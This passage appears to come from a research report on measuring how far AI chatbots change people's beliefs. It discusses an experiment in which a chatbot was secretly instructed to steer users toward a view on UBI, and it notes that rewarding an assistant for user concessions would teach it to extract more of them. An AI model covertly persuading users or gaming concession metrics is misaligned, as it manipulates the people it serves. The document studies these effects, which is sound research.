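The stealth chatbot's hidden instructions allowed it to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a chat about jobs or taxes. Participants were paid for each week in which they held ten conversations, on any topic they liked. Weekly surveys included one question on UBI among others about AI and other policies. The final survey asked three UBI questions just before the embedded chat and again just after it. The first set of answers was used to measure the effect of eight weeks of stealth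 persuasion, and the second that of the overt conversation. In each group, 81% of people answered the final survey.

Stealth persuasion moved attitudes 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, so the effect is barely distinguishable from none. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect. One overt conversation moved attitudes 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the overt conversation shifted votes by 21 percentage points, while the estimated effect of stealth persuasion was 1 point and consistent with zero.

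The experiment could detect such a small effect only because it had several earlier UBI ratings from each person and asked three questions at the end. Without adjusting for the earlier ratings, the standard error would have been roughly twice as large.

Many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third had been in a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all groups, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

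Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on people the chatbot actually argued with, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect, 0.034 SD, by that difference and got 0.068 SD (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). This assumes that the instruction changed attitudes only through those conversations. Even the top of the interval is well under half the effect of the overt conversation, so low exposure accounts for only part of the gap.

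The stealth arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing probably contributed too, because the overt group answered immediately, while the stealth group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for UBI within the previous day, the estimate for those exposed was 0.14 SD. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data, and it selects people by what they did during the experiment. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for UBI heard more than twice as many arguments but changed no more.

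Velez and colleagues say that some features of their study probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and the payments and added topics created more opportunities for persuasion. Other features may have made it harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Participants had used the platform for only about four weeks before the treatment, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment does not show how long either effect on UBI attitudes lasted.

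### From paid conversations to everyday ones

A paid study estimates how far a persuasive conversation moves people. The effect on all of an assistant's users also depends on how often such conversations happen. If disputing a claim moves people by 3 points, but the assistant disputes it with only 2% of its users, the average user moves by 0.06 points. With σ = 25 and ρ = 0.7, detecting that in a survey of all users would take about 1.4 million people per group. Even popular subjects can come up rarely. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

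The rarity of a subject matters less for checking concessions, because a concession can occur only after the subject has come up. A developer with a million concessions wants to know what share of them reflect real belief change, and that share could be the same whether they come from 1% of conversations or half. So the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 doesn't justify discounting concessions by a factor of ten.

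The experiment doesn't show how far an overt argument would move people who had raised the subject themselves, because all of its overt conversations took place inside a survey. Such people may care more about the subject and be harder to move. They can also close the window at any time, so they have less need to write "you're right" to end a tiring argument than a paid participant who has to finish the task. Verbal-only concessions might therefore be rarer in ordinary use, but users who leave without conceding are never counted.

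Researchers can measure this directly by surveying people who raise the claim in ordinary use. They should select people by their opening message, which users write before the assistant replies. Selecting by anything later in the conversation would undermine the random assignment if one version of the assistant steers more conversations towards the claim than another. Weekly surveys like those of Velez and colleagues can supply the belief ratings. The last survey before the conversation gives a baseline from a few days earlier, and the next gives a rating up to a week afterwards, when the assistant's argument is less fresh.

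## Ruling out changes produced by the study itself

A person's rating of "closing the city centre to cars would ruin its shops" can fall from 80 to 70 after a chat without any change in what they believe. They may be trying to help the researchers, or to look consistent with something they typed a minute ago. Their first rating may have been unusually high, or an earlier question may have influenced it. Comparing the result with a control conversation removes some of these effects, but not all.

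### How ratings move when beliefs don't

Participants often try to work out what researchers hope to find, and some change their answers to match. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) summarises Martin Orne's 1962 argument that people who want to be "good subjects" look for clues in the recruitment materials, the study and their dealings with the researchers, and then do what they think the researchers expect. These clues, called demand characteristics, are obvious in an AI persuasion experiment. The participant rates a claim on a slider, an assistant argues against it for ten minutes, and the participant rates it again. Someone may lower their rating from 80 to 72 just to be helpful. People in the control group, who talked about cats and dogs, don't know which way to move theirs, so a comparison of the two groups counts that drop as persuasion.

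The wish to seem consistent can also move a rating. A user who typed "you're right" out of politeness may feel awkward about putting the slider back at 80, and choose 65 instead. The concession itself has then lowered the rating that was meant to check it. The control conversation doesn't reveal this effect, because nobody in it concedes anything about the shops. Rewarding the assistant for concessions makes the problem worse, because it learns to obtain more of them. Researchers can measure the effect by having the assistant make the same arguments to everyone but ask "Would you accept at least that much?" at the end of a random half of the chats. If ratings fall further in that half, the request caused the extra fall. Some of that extra fall may still be real belief change, because people can talk themselves into a view, as Kelman's pupils may have done while writing their essays.

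Regression to the mean requires no motive at all. Any rating includes some random error, and people whom researchers select for giving high ratings are more likely than others to have erred upwards. When they answer again, their average falls. If the two sets of ratings vary equally and have correlation ρ, people who first answered x will answer on average

m + ρ(x − m)

the second time, where m is the average of the whole group they came from. With m = 60 and ρ = 0.7, people who started at 80 will average 74, although nobody has reconsidered anything. With the correlation of 0.94 that Frantzi and colleagues found within one sitting, they will average 78.8. A control group selected in the same way regresses by the same amount, so comparing the groups removes this effect.

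The order of questions matters because people rarely have a number ready when asked how strongly they believe something, so they put one together from whatever comes to mind. Someone who has just answered questions about road deaths may rate the claim about shops lower than someone who has just answered questions about boarded-up high streets. If writing out the reasons for a belief raises the baseline rating, a later drop back to normal will look like persuasion. Writing them out could also lower the baseline if people notice that their reasons are weak.

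### Taking the DebunkBot experiment apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested several of these explanations for their own DebunkBot result. They repeated the procedure with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory on one page and the evidence for it on the next, then rated a one-sentence summary from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, much as in the study by Ballot and colleagues. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or higher, so regression to the mean could have lowered the second ratings.

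The first experiment compared eight versions of the procedure, using GPT-4.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 333 | 10.9 |
| Researchers announced that the AI would try to change people's minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the chat as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be brief | 137 | 13.8 |
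| People rated the belief before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Rated sentence left out people's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard chat. If participants had been lowering their ratings to oblige, announcing the aim should have made the fall larger by showing them what was wanted. After adjustment for initial belief, the fall was 1.8 points smaller with the announcement than in the standard chat, with a 95% credible interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. This is weaker evidence against demand than it looks, because the AI spent three long messages disputing the theory, and most people had probably worked out the aim by the second rating without the announcement. People expect to disagree in a debate, so if courtesy towards the AI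 had caused much of the fall, calling the chat a debate should have reduced it.

People who rated the belief before describing their evidence gave an average first rating of 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the standard version, where people described their evidence first. Describing the evidence had therefore not inflated the first rating. Ratings fell by about the same amount in both orders.

A lower rating may mean that someone conceded only a detail of their evidence. Suppose the rated sentence was "closing the centre would ruin its shops because deliveries would stop". A person could lower their rating after learning that vans could still come before ten, while remaining sure that the shops would close. The coding scheme for transcripts would count this as a granted sub-point, but in the survey it would look like a loss of belief in the claim itself. Leaving people's evidence out of the rated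 sentence tested for this. Ratings fell at least as much when the sentence contained only the theory, so concessions about details don't seem to explain the fall.

A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, added a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points after the control conversation, compared with 14.6 points after the standard chat. Regression to the mean and any other effects of answering twice therefore account for about a tenth of the fall. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% finished below it after the standard chat, compared with 1.5% after the control conversation. More people dropped out during the standard chat (5.1%) than during the control conversation (2.4%), but counting every dropout as unchanged still left an effect of 12.5 points.

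The chats without facts are better evidence about obligingness than the announcement is. In these chats the AI still told participants that their theory was false, and another model rated its rapport with them about as high as in the standard version. It mostly replaced evidence with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, averaging 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Participants could see just as easily which way the AI was trying to move them, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points. If obligingness, courtesy and regression to the mean were equally strong in both versions, they explain at most about 3.8 of the 10.9 points. They may not have been, because a good argument gives an obliging person an acceptable reason to move the slider. When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose ratings had fallen credited facts and logic,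 but someone who was only being obliging could have given the same answer.

Good arguments could also draw more concessions, which would put more pressure on people to be consistent. In the second experiment, one group of 364 people read a single message tailored to their theory instead of chatting, so they had no chance to concede anything. The message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full chat, with a credible interval from 58% to 101%. Consistency with concessions typed in the chat could therefore explain about a fifth of the effect, or about two fifths at the low end of the interval, and the chat's extra arguments probably account for some of that. These estimates apply to a bot that nobody had trained to collect concessions.

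These comparisons can't reliably detect small biases. Each one in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, but would usually have missed a difference of 3 points. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 555 people per group, four times as many as heard the announcement. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant may well be looking for a difference of 3 points or less.

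### Testing for obligingness directly

Mummolo and Peterson randomly told people what a study was meant to show. They repeated five published experiments, including one on whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party, in surveys with more than 12,000 participants. Some participants received no information about the hypothesis, while others received a hint or a full statement of it. In one survey the researchers told some people to expect an effect in one direction and others to expect the opposite. This deals with the problem that people may have guessed the aim already, since they can't have guessed both. The bias is the difference between two treatment effects:

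bias = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people not told

Telling people the hypothesis did not make the effects larger, possibly because many weren't paying attention. Without any help, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis in full raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people could produce the expected result by offering some of them a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, though the second increase was borderline. It had no detectable effect on participants from a commercial survey company. So some people can produce the expected result, but they don't seem to do it without being paid to.

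Mummolo and Peterson also estimated a worst case. They took people who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey and compared their responses to the next experiment with those of people who hadn't. Because the guess came before the next treatment, that treatment could not have changed who was in each group. The effect was 6 points larger among the guessers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it came entirely from guessers trying to oblige the researchers, the average effect would be inflated by 2 to 3 points, for example from 18 to 21. Mummolo and Peterson consider this too small to matter except in studies of very small effects, but some AI persuasion studies do measure very small effects. If a chat appears to move ratings by 3 points, a bias of 2 or 3 points could account for nearly all of that change.

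Another approach is to deliberately push answers in both directions. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments that did this with about 19,000 people and 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The undistorted answer should lie between the two groups' answers, as long as these cues are stronger than any hints already in the study and people tend to comply with them. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and grew to 0.6 when the researchers asked for the change as a favour. On a belief scale with a standard deviation of 25, these gaps would be about 3 and 15 points.

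The same method can put limits on the effect of a chat. Suppose researchers give random halves of both groups opposite cues just before the second rating of the claim about shops, and obtain these invented averages:

| Group | Cue to expect higher ratings | Cue to expect lower ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 67 | 64 |
| Control | 70 | 68 |

The largest effect compatible with these numbers is 64 − 70 = −6, and the smallest is 67 − 68 = −1. Before allowing for sampling error, the chat lowered belief by between 1 and 6 points, so obligingness alone did not produce the result. The cues should come after the chat, because a cue given before it might lead people to argue harder with the assistant. In an experiment by de Quidt and colleagues on whether pay makes people work harder, the milder cues gave a range whose width was about 11% of the estimated effect. The range will be a much larger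 share of the effect when the effect is small.

### From surveys to friendly chats

It is unclear how well these findings carry over to long chats. Mummolo and Peterson consider demand effects least likely in automated online surveys. Participants in laboratory studies pick up cues mainly from the researchers they deal with, and an online survey has no researcher present. Participants who see only one version of a survey may also find it hard to infer the whole design. A chat gives participants something like a person to please, because the assistant responds warmly to what they write, and its arguments make the expected direction of change obvious.

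Chats may also hold people's attention better than surveys do. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports that Sood, who had studied workers on Mechanical Turk, objected that Mummolo and Peterson may have found no demand effects only because their participants weren't paying attention. If so, their finding is weaker evidence that demand effects are absent in people who have just spent ten minutes typing replies.

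But paying attention and knowing the aim can also make people resist. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model that usually argued against their initial position. Without a warning, their attitudes moved 8.4 points in the model's direction. A short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, some people were also told which side the model would argue. This would have shown participants who wanted to please the researchers which way to move, but it made no significant difference, and the warnings still reduced persuasion.

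This seems to conflict with the small effect of the announcement in *Just the Facts*, but both results could be right, since a reduction of 40% lies within the margin of error of each. The warning also went further than announcing the aim, because it gave people a reason to distrust what they read. Political attitudes may also respond differently from beliefs about conspiracies. Finally, the warning may have created a demand effect of its own, since people who have just read that AI can manipulate them may guess that the researchers hope to see them resist. People trying to please the researchers might also have lowered their ratings of trust in AI generally. The warnings did not significantly reduce those ratings, which counts a little against this explanation.

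An announcement before a chat is a poor test of demand effects because it can make some people more obliging and others more resistant. If these reactions each shift the average by 4 points in opposite directions, the researchers will see no effect.

Obligingness may also explain part of the gap that Velez and colleagues found between stealth persuasion and one overt conversation, because the overt group gave its second answers right after the conversation. If obligingness contributed as much as 0.13 standard deviations, 0.23 of the 0.36 would remain, still far more than the 0.034 from stealth persuasion. This check is rough because the 0.13 comes from economic tasks, not conversations.

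### Making a rating harder to fake

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. For belief ratings, good design means giving people fewer clues about the expected answer and less reason to give it.

People can easily move a slider a little as a favour, without changing their minds. In the main experiment of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the published reviews, one referee worried that people might "concede intangible support (i.e. moving 100 to 98)". Lin and colleagues replied that they had also asked people whom they would vote for that day. The share choosing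 the AI's candidate rose by about 2 percentage points. In later experiments in Canada and Poland, it rose by about 10 points among people who had not supported that candidate at first. This is a good answer to the worry about token movements, because people choosing between candidates can't move their answer only slightly. But they can still choose a different name in a survey without consequence.

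Another referee objected that the researchers had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues answered that they had deliberately told participants the study's purpose before the election to avoid influencing the vote, and they acknowledged that this left them with self-reports. Because they had tried to undo any effect before election day, they couldn't use the votes to confirm it. The initial instructions had said that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. This may have hidden the hypothesis at first, but probably not after participants had read several paragraphs praising one candidate.

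Researchers can also separate the survey from the persuasion. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow progressive-leaning creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months. They surveyed participants in August 2024, shortly before the November election, and in January 2025. To get people to watch, the researchers paid some of them $20 for each quiz they answered correctly. The quizzes covered only the creators' non-political content, such as recipes or fashion, so participants were never paid for holding an opinion. A placebo group followed creators who rarely discussed politics.

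One comparison in this experiment is directly relevant to demand effects. Some participants followed mainly political creators, and others followed lifestyle creators who only occasionally raised a policy issue. The study's aim was surely easier to guess in the political group, so if guessing had driven the results, that group should have moved further on policy. But the effects were largely indistinguishable and, if anything, slightly larger in the lifestyle group. The effects were modest, about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the placebo group. Participants also still knew that a research team was paying them to follow particular people.

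The experiment also shows that a placebo can have effects of its own. People in the placebo group, who followed non-political creators, became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues attribute this to participants spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was prominent. Part of the difference between the treatment and placebo groups therefore came from the placebo. A control conversation with an assistant could also have effects, for instance by making people trust the assistant more, so it is useful to add a group that has no conversation.

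Separation works best when participants can see no link between the survey and the persuasion. Broockman and colleagues recommend this for field experiments, in which a canvasser or an advertisement delivers the message and people later answer a seemingly unrelated survey. To check an assistant, a polling company could ask the assistant's users to rate 30 statements about city life, including one about shops in a car-free centre, without mentioning the assistant. The researchers would use a code to match the answers to the chats. They should get consent to combine the data beforehand, in terms broad enough not to reveal the claim, and explain the full purpose at the end. The survey would seem to come from people with no interest in the chat, so users would have no reason to adjust their answers to please them.

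The other 29 statements act as distractors, but some can also help check whether people are answering according to what they think the study is about. Researchers can include a claim that a helpful participant might expect to change although the assistant gave no reason to change it, such as "Cycling is good for local business". If ratings of this claim move as much as ratings of the claim about shops, people may be responding to the study's apparent purpose. This result would justify looking further but wouldn't prove that they are, because real belief changes also spread to related claims. Randomising the order of the statements keeps any one of them from always influencing the next.

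When a claim can be checked, researchers can pay participants for accurate answers. Mummolo and Peterson mention earlier work by Bullock and colleagues in which bonuses about the size of theirs halved the gap between the parties' supporters on factual questions. Some people had apparently been giving answers they didn't fully believe. In the shops example, researchers could ask how many shops closed in a particular city after it banned cars, and pay for estimates close to the true figure. Someone who had only pretended to be persuaded would then lose money by keeping up the pretence. Researchers could also ask for a donation or a signature, which requires people to do more than move a slider.

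### Does a lasting change rule out demand?

The change in belief in the original DebunkBot experiment was still there two months later, and *Just the Facts* argues that it is therefore unlikely to be "a fleeting demand artifact". This is a good argument against the possibility that participants were only being obliging in the moment. Someone who lowered a rating because the chat had been pleasant, or because they had just typed "you're right", has little reason to do the same two months later.

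A follow-up does less to rule out the effects of memory. Few people will remember that they answered 43, but many could remember that they greatly lowered their rating on the moon landing, and give a similar answer to appear consistent. If the same research team sends the follow-up, with the same sentence and slider, a participant who wanted to help the researchers the first time can recognise the original cues and help again.

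The amount an effect fades gives a rough limit on how much of it obligingness could explain. If obligingness lowers the immediate and delayed ratings by the same amount, that amount can't be larger than the effect that remains at the end. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after an average of 41 days, so constant obligingness could explain at most about a third of the immediate effect. An effect that barely fades sets almost no limit, because lasting persuasion and repeated obligingness would both produce it.

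Researchers can vary the follow-up survey to test whether the chat's effect comes from participants remembering their earlier answer or wanting to please the original team. They could randomly split participants into three groups. The first would get a survey that openly continues the study and uses the original wording of the claim. The second would get a seemingly unrelated list of 30 statements from a polling company, with the claim reworded as "Most shops in the centre would survive a ban on cars". The third should get the reworded claim in the original team's survey, to separate the effect of the new wording from that of the unfamiliar sender. If the chat's effect is just as large in the polling company's survey, neither explanation is likely.

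## Asking again weeks or months later

A delayed rating shows how much of a belief change remains days to months after the chat. What researchers learn from it depends on how long they wait, whether they also contact the control group, and who responds.

### Choosing the delay

The wait should be long enough for people to stop thinking about the assistant and to forget the rating they last gave. But a longer wait makes the effect harder to detect, because effects usually shrink and fewer people answer. Suppose a chat moves ratings by 3 points and 40% of that effect remains at the follow-up. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting 1.2 points takes about 3,470 people per group, compared with 555 for the full 3 points. If 30% of people don't answer the follow-up, the researchers have to start with nearly 5,000 per group.

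Ending follow-up too early can also make an effect seem more lasting than it may be. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who held a misconception about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Others read a textbook-style passage about it or had a neutral chat. Ten days later, belief was 12 points lower after the AI conversation than after the passage. By two months, the difference was 8 points and no longer statistically reliable.

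It therefore helps to follow up at least twice, for instance after two weeks and three months. However, each survey reminds people of the claim and gives them another answer to be consistent with. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to only one of the dates, though they then need more people.

The assistant also shouldn't argue about the claim again before the follow-up. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who each kept the same model and topic throughout. An opinion given in the fourth week could reflect any of the four conversations. The data are useful for studying repeated persuasion, but not for measuring how quickly the effect of one conversation fades.

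Researchers normally explain a study to participants when it ends, and learning that the assistant was instructed to argue for one side may undo some of the persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed people at the end of the first session, so the 36% to 42% of the effect that they found a month later had persisted despite the debriefing. If an ethics committee agrees, researchers can postpone the full explanation until after the last survey. Otherwise, they should at least give both groups the same explanation.

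### Calculating the retained share

The retained share is

R = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

Each effect is the difference between the assistant group and the control group, adjusted for the baseline rating. Both effects should be measured in the same people. Suppose a chat moves ratings by 10 points on average across everyone, but by 12 points among the people who later answer the follow-up, and 6 of those 12 points remain at the follow-up. Their retained share is 6/12, or 50%. Dividing by the 10 points measured in everyone would incorrectly give 60%, because the two effects would come from different groups of people.

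The average ratings that Corbett and Tangen report for people who answered every survey show why the control group is needed:

| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the misconception | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In the AI group, belief fell by 38.9 points at first and was still 34.1 points below the baseline two months later. In the neutral group, it fell by 3.7 points at first and was 13.7 points below the baseline after two months. Subtracting the neutral group's falls leaves an effect of 35.1 points just after the conversation and 20.3 points at two months, so the retained share is 58%. Without that subtraction, it would appear to be 88%.

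Regression to the mean probably explains much of the fall in the neutral group. The researchers used the statement each person had rated highest out of 16, so many of the first ratings were unusually high. Someone who answers again a few minutes later can repeat the number from memory, so the regression appears only once they have forgotten it. Some people may also have looked up the statements after seeing them so often.

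The retained share is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, so it can be very imprecise, and it is meaningless when the immediate effect is close to zero. Researchers should report the immediate and delayed effects along with it.

### When people don't come back

People who found a chat tiresome may be less willing to answer another survey from the same researchers. If the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, the comparison is still fair for those who remain. But if unpersuaded people leave the assistant group while similar people stay in the control group, this differential attrition will make the assistant group look more persuaded than it should.

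Groups with equal response rates can still differ in who drops out, because one could lose its sceptics while the other loses an equal number of bored people. For the final survey of their stealth persuasion experiment, Velez and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's group predicted whether they answered, and whether the groups' respondents differed in 20 characteristics measured beforehand. They had committed in advance to reweighting the results if either test gave a p-value below .05, and neither did.

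Reweighting makes the respondents resemble the original group. Researchers estimate each person's probability of answering from what they know about everyone in that group, then weight each respondent by one divided by that probability. Suppose half of an assistant group of 500 were initially sure of the claim and half unsure. The chat lowers ratings by 2 points among the sure and 8 points among the unsure, for an average of 5. If 150 of the sure and 225 of the unsure return, the average fall among respondents is 5.6 points. Weighting the sure by 1/0.6 and the unsure by 1/0.9 brings the average back to 5.

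The immediate rating is particularly useful for estimating these probabilities because almost everyone gives one and it shows who left the chat unpersuaded. But reweighting can't correct for things nobody measured. For example, someone may have changed their mind back after an argument at home and then ignored the survey out of embarrassment.

Bounding instead calculates how far the missing people could have distorted the result. To illustrate one such method, Lee bounds, suppose a study has ten people per group. All ten in the control group answer the follow-up, and their ratings have changed since the baseline by −10, −6, −4, −2, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 points, an average of 0. Only eight people in the assistant group answer, and their ratings have changed by an average of −5 points, so the simple estimate of the effect is −5.

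Two people in the control group would presumably have dropped out if they had talked with the assistant, but nobody knows which two. If they are the two whose ratings fell most, the other eight average +2 and the effect is −7. If they are the two whose ratings rose most, the other eight average −2 and the effect is −3. Before allowing for sampling error, the effect among people who would have answered either way is therefore between −7 and −3. This assumes that talking with the assistant made some people less likely to answer the follow-up and nobody more likely.

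The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much attrition could matter in the study by Corbett and Tangen. After two months, 11.2% of the AI group and 20.0% of the neutral group had dropped out. Equalizing the response rates would require removing about a tenth of the AI group's respondents. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 30, so if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, removing the highest or lowest tenth moves the average by about 6 points. An effect of 20 points could then be anything from 14 to 26. The uneven dropout doesn't cast doubt on the finding that some effect remained, but it makes the retained share of 58% less certain. Corbett and Tangen found no difference in initial belief between people who dropped out and people who stayed, which is mildly reassuring, although the test combined all three groups and covered only one characteristic.

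A quicker check is to assume that everyone missing from the follow-up returned to their baseline rating. In the study with ten people per group, this would shrink the effect from −5 to −4. Costello and colleagues made this assumption about the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up in their original DebunkBot experiment, and still found an effect of 12.7 points on belief in conspiracy theories (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 15.9). The assumption is cautious but isn't the worst case, because some of the missing people could have come to believe the theory more strongly than at baseline.

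Keeping only people who complete every survey is riskier when there are many surveys. Of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI*, 814 finished all four conversations, and Carrillo and colleagues kept 770 after quality checks. People willing to debate a chatbot four times may be unusually open to it or unusually patient.

### What the follow-ups have found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had the longest follow-up. The study compared leading AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on ten British policy issues. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers invited all participants back. In the three studies that measured attitudes, 2,782 people responded, about 69% of the original participants. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.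 Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with AI and those who had talked with humans.

Sheen's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), tested whether GPT-3.5 could make 632 Americans more favourable to a legal market in kidneys. The control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own view. Sheen asked participants for their views again after one, seven and eighteen weeks, and 350 people remained at eighteen weeks.

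*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken 1,968 people's political views. GPT-4 reduced their confidence in those views but did not increase it, and the reduction persisted for up to 21 days. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the reduction at about 4 points.

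Velez and colleagues also kept surveying people after the side experiment in which they had instructed a chatbot to speak well of social media. They ran the last survey about nine weeks after removing the instruction.

| Study | What people rated | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 1 month | – | – | 36–42% |
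| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 41 days | 2–3 points | About 1 point | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | British policies | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| The same study: human persuaders | British policies | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | About 60% |
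| The same experiment | Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | 16% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Psychology misconceptions | 2 months | 35 points | 20 points | 58% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable fall | Near 100% |
| Sheen | Kidney markets | 18 weeks | Clearly above zero | Not clearly above zero | Unclear |
| Sevi and Mekik | Confidence in political views | 10–21 days | About 4 points | Still detectable | Unclear |

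The studies of policies and candidates have quite similar results after about a month, with somewhat over a third of the effect remaining. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments by Lin and colleagues, takes this as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. That is fair, but an immediate survey still overstates the effect a month later by a factor of two or three.

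The 2026 study's estimates of the share of each effect that lasted are imprecise. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 corresponds to 3% to 26% of the original 12.9 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, with an interval of −1.1 to 1.9 points. With intervals this wide, it is unclear whether the AI retained a larger share of its effect than the humans did. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

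Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up showed no sign that AI persuasion fades faster, though they had a reason to expect it would. The models sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less time to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. A developer therefore has no good reason to treat belief change as less durable merely because an AI produced it.

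Sheen's study, with 350 people and a single question, was too small to distinguish an effect that lasted from one that disappeared. After eighteen weeks, people who had talked with the chatbot still favoured kidney markets more than they had at the beginning (4.27 compared with 3.95 on a nine-point scale, p = .012), while the control group had barely moved (3.57 compared with 3.61). The rise in the chatbot group doesn't establish that the effect lasted, because the effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, 0.36 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .15). The results don't show that the effect faded either, because Sheen also found no significant change in it over time.

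A report that an effect persisted can also be accurate when much of the effect has faded. If confidence in political views recovered as fast as opinions did in the 2025 experiments, about half of the 4-point reduction would remain after 21 days, and a large enough study would still detect those 2 points.

### How fast the effects fade

Studies with different delays are easier to compare if each retained share is converted into a half-life, the time it takes for half of the effect to disappear. If an effect loses the same proportion every month, the share left after t months is

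R = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the half-life. Solving for h gives

h = t × ln 0.5 / ln R

With 36% left after one month, the half-life h is 0.693/1.022, or about 0.7 months. With 42% left, it is about 0.8 months. Lin and colleagues found a third left after 41 days, which gives about 0.85 months. The fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, the median delay for most of the people in that follow-up, gives about 3.6 months.

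These half-lives can't both describe the same steady decay. With a half-life of 0.8 months, the 12.9 points would have shrunk to about two thousandths of a point after ten months, not 1.9. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of the effect would remain after one month, about twice what the 2025 experiments found.

Part of the effect may disappear quickly and the rest slowly. Suppose 60% of it has a half-life of one week and 40% has a half-life of seven months. Then 39% of the effect would remain after one month and 15% after ten, close to both results. Other combinations would fit equally well, because two observations can't determine three unknown numbers. Still, this kind of curve makes sense if people soon forget the details of an argument but sometimes keep its conclusion.

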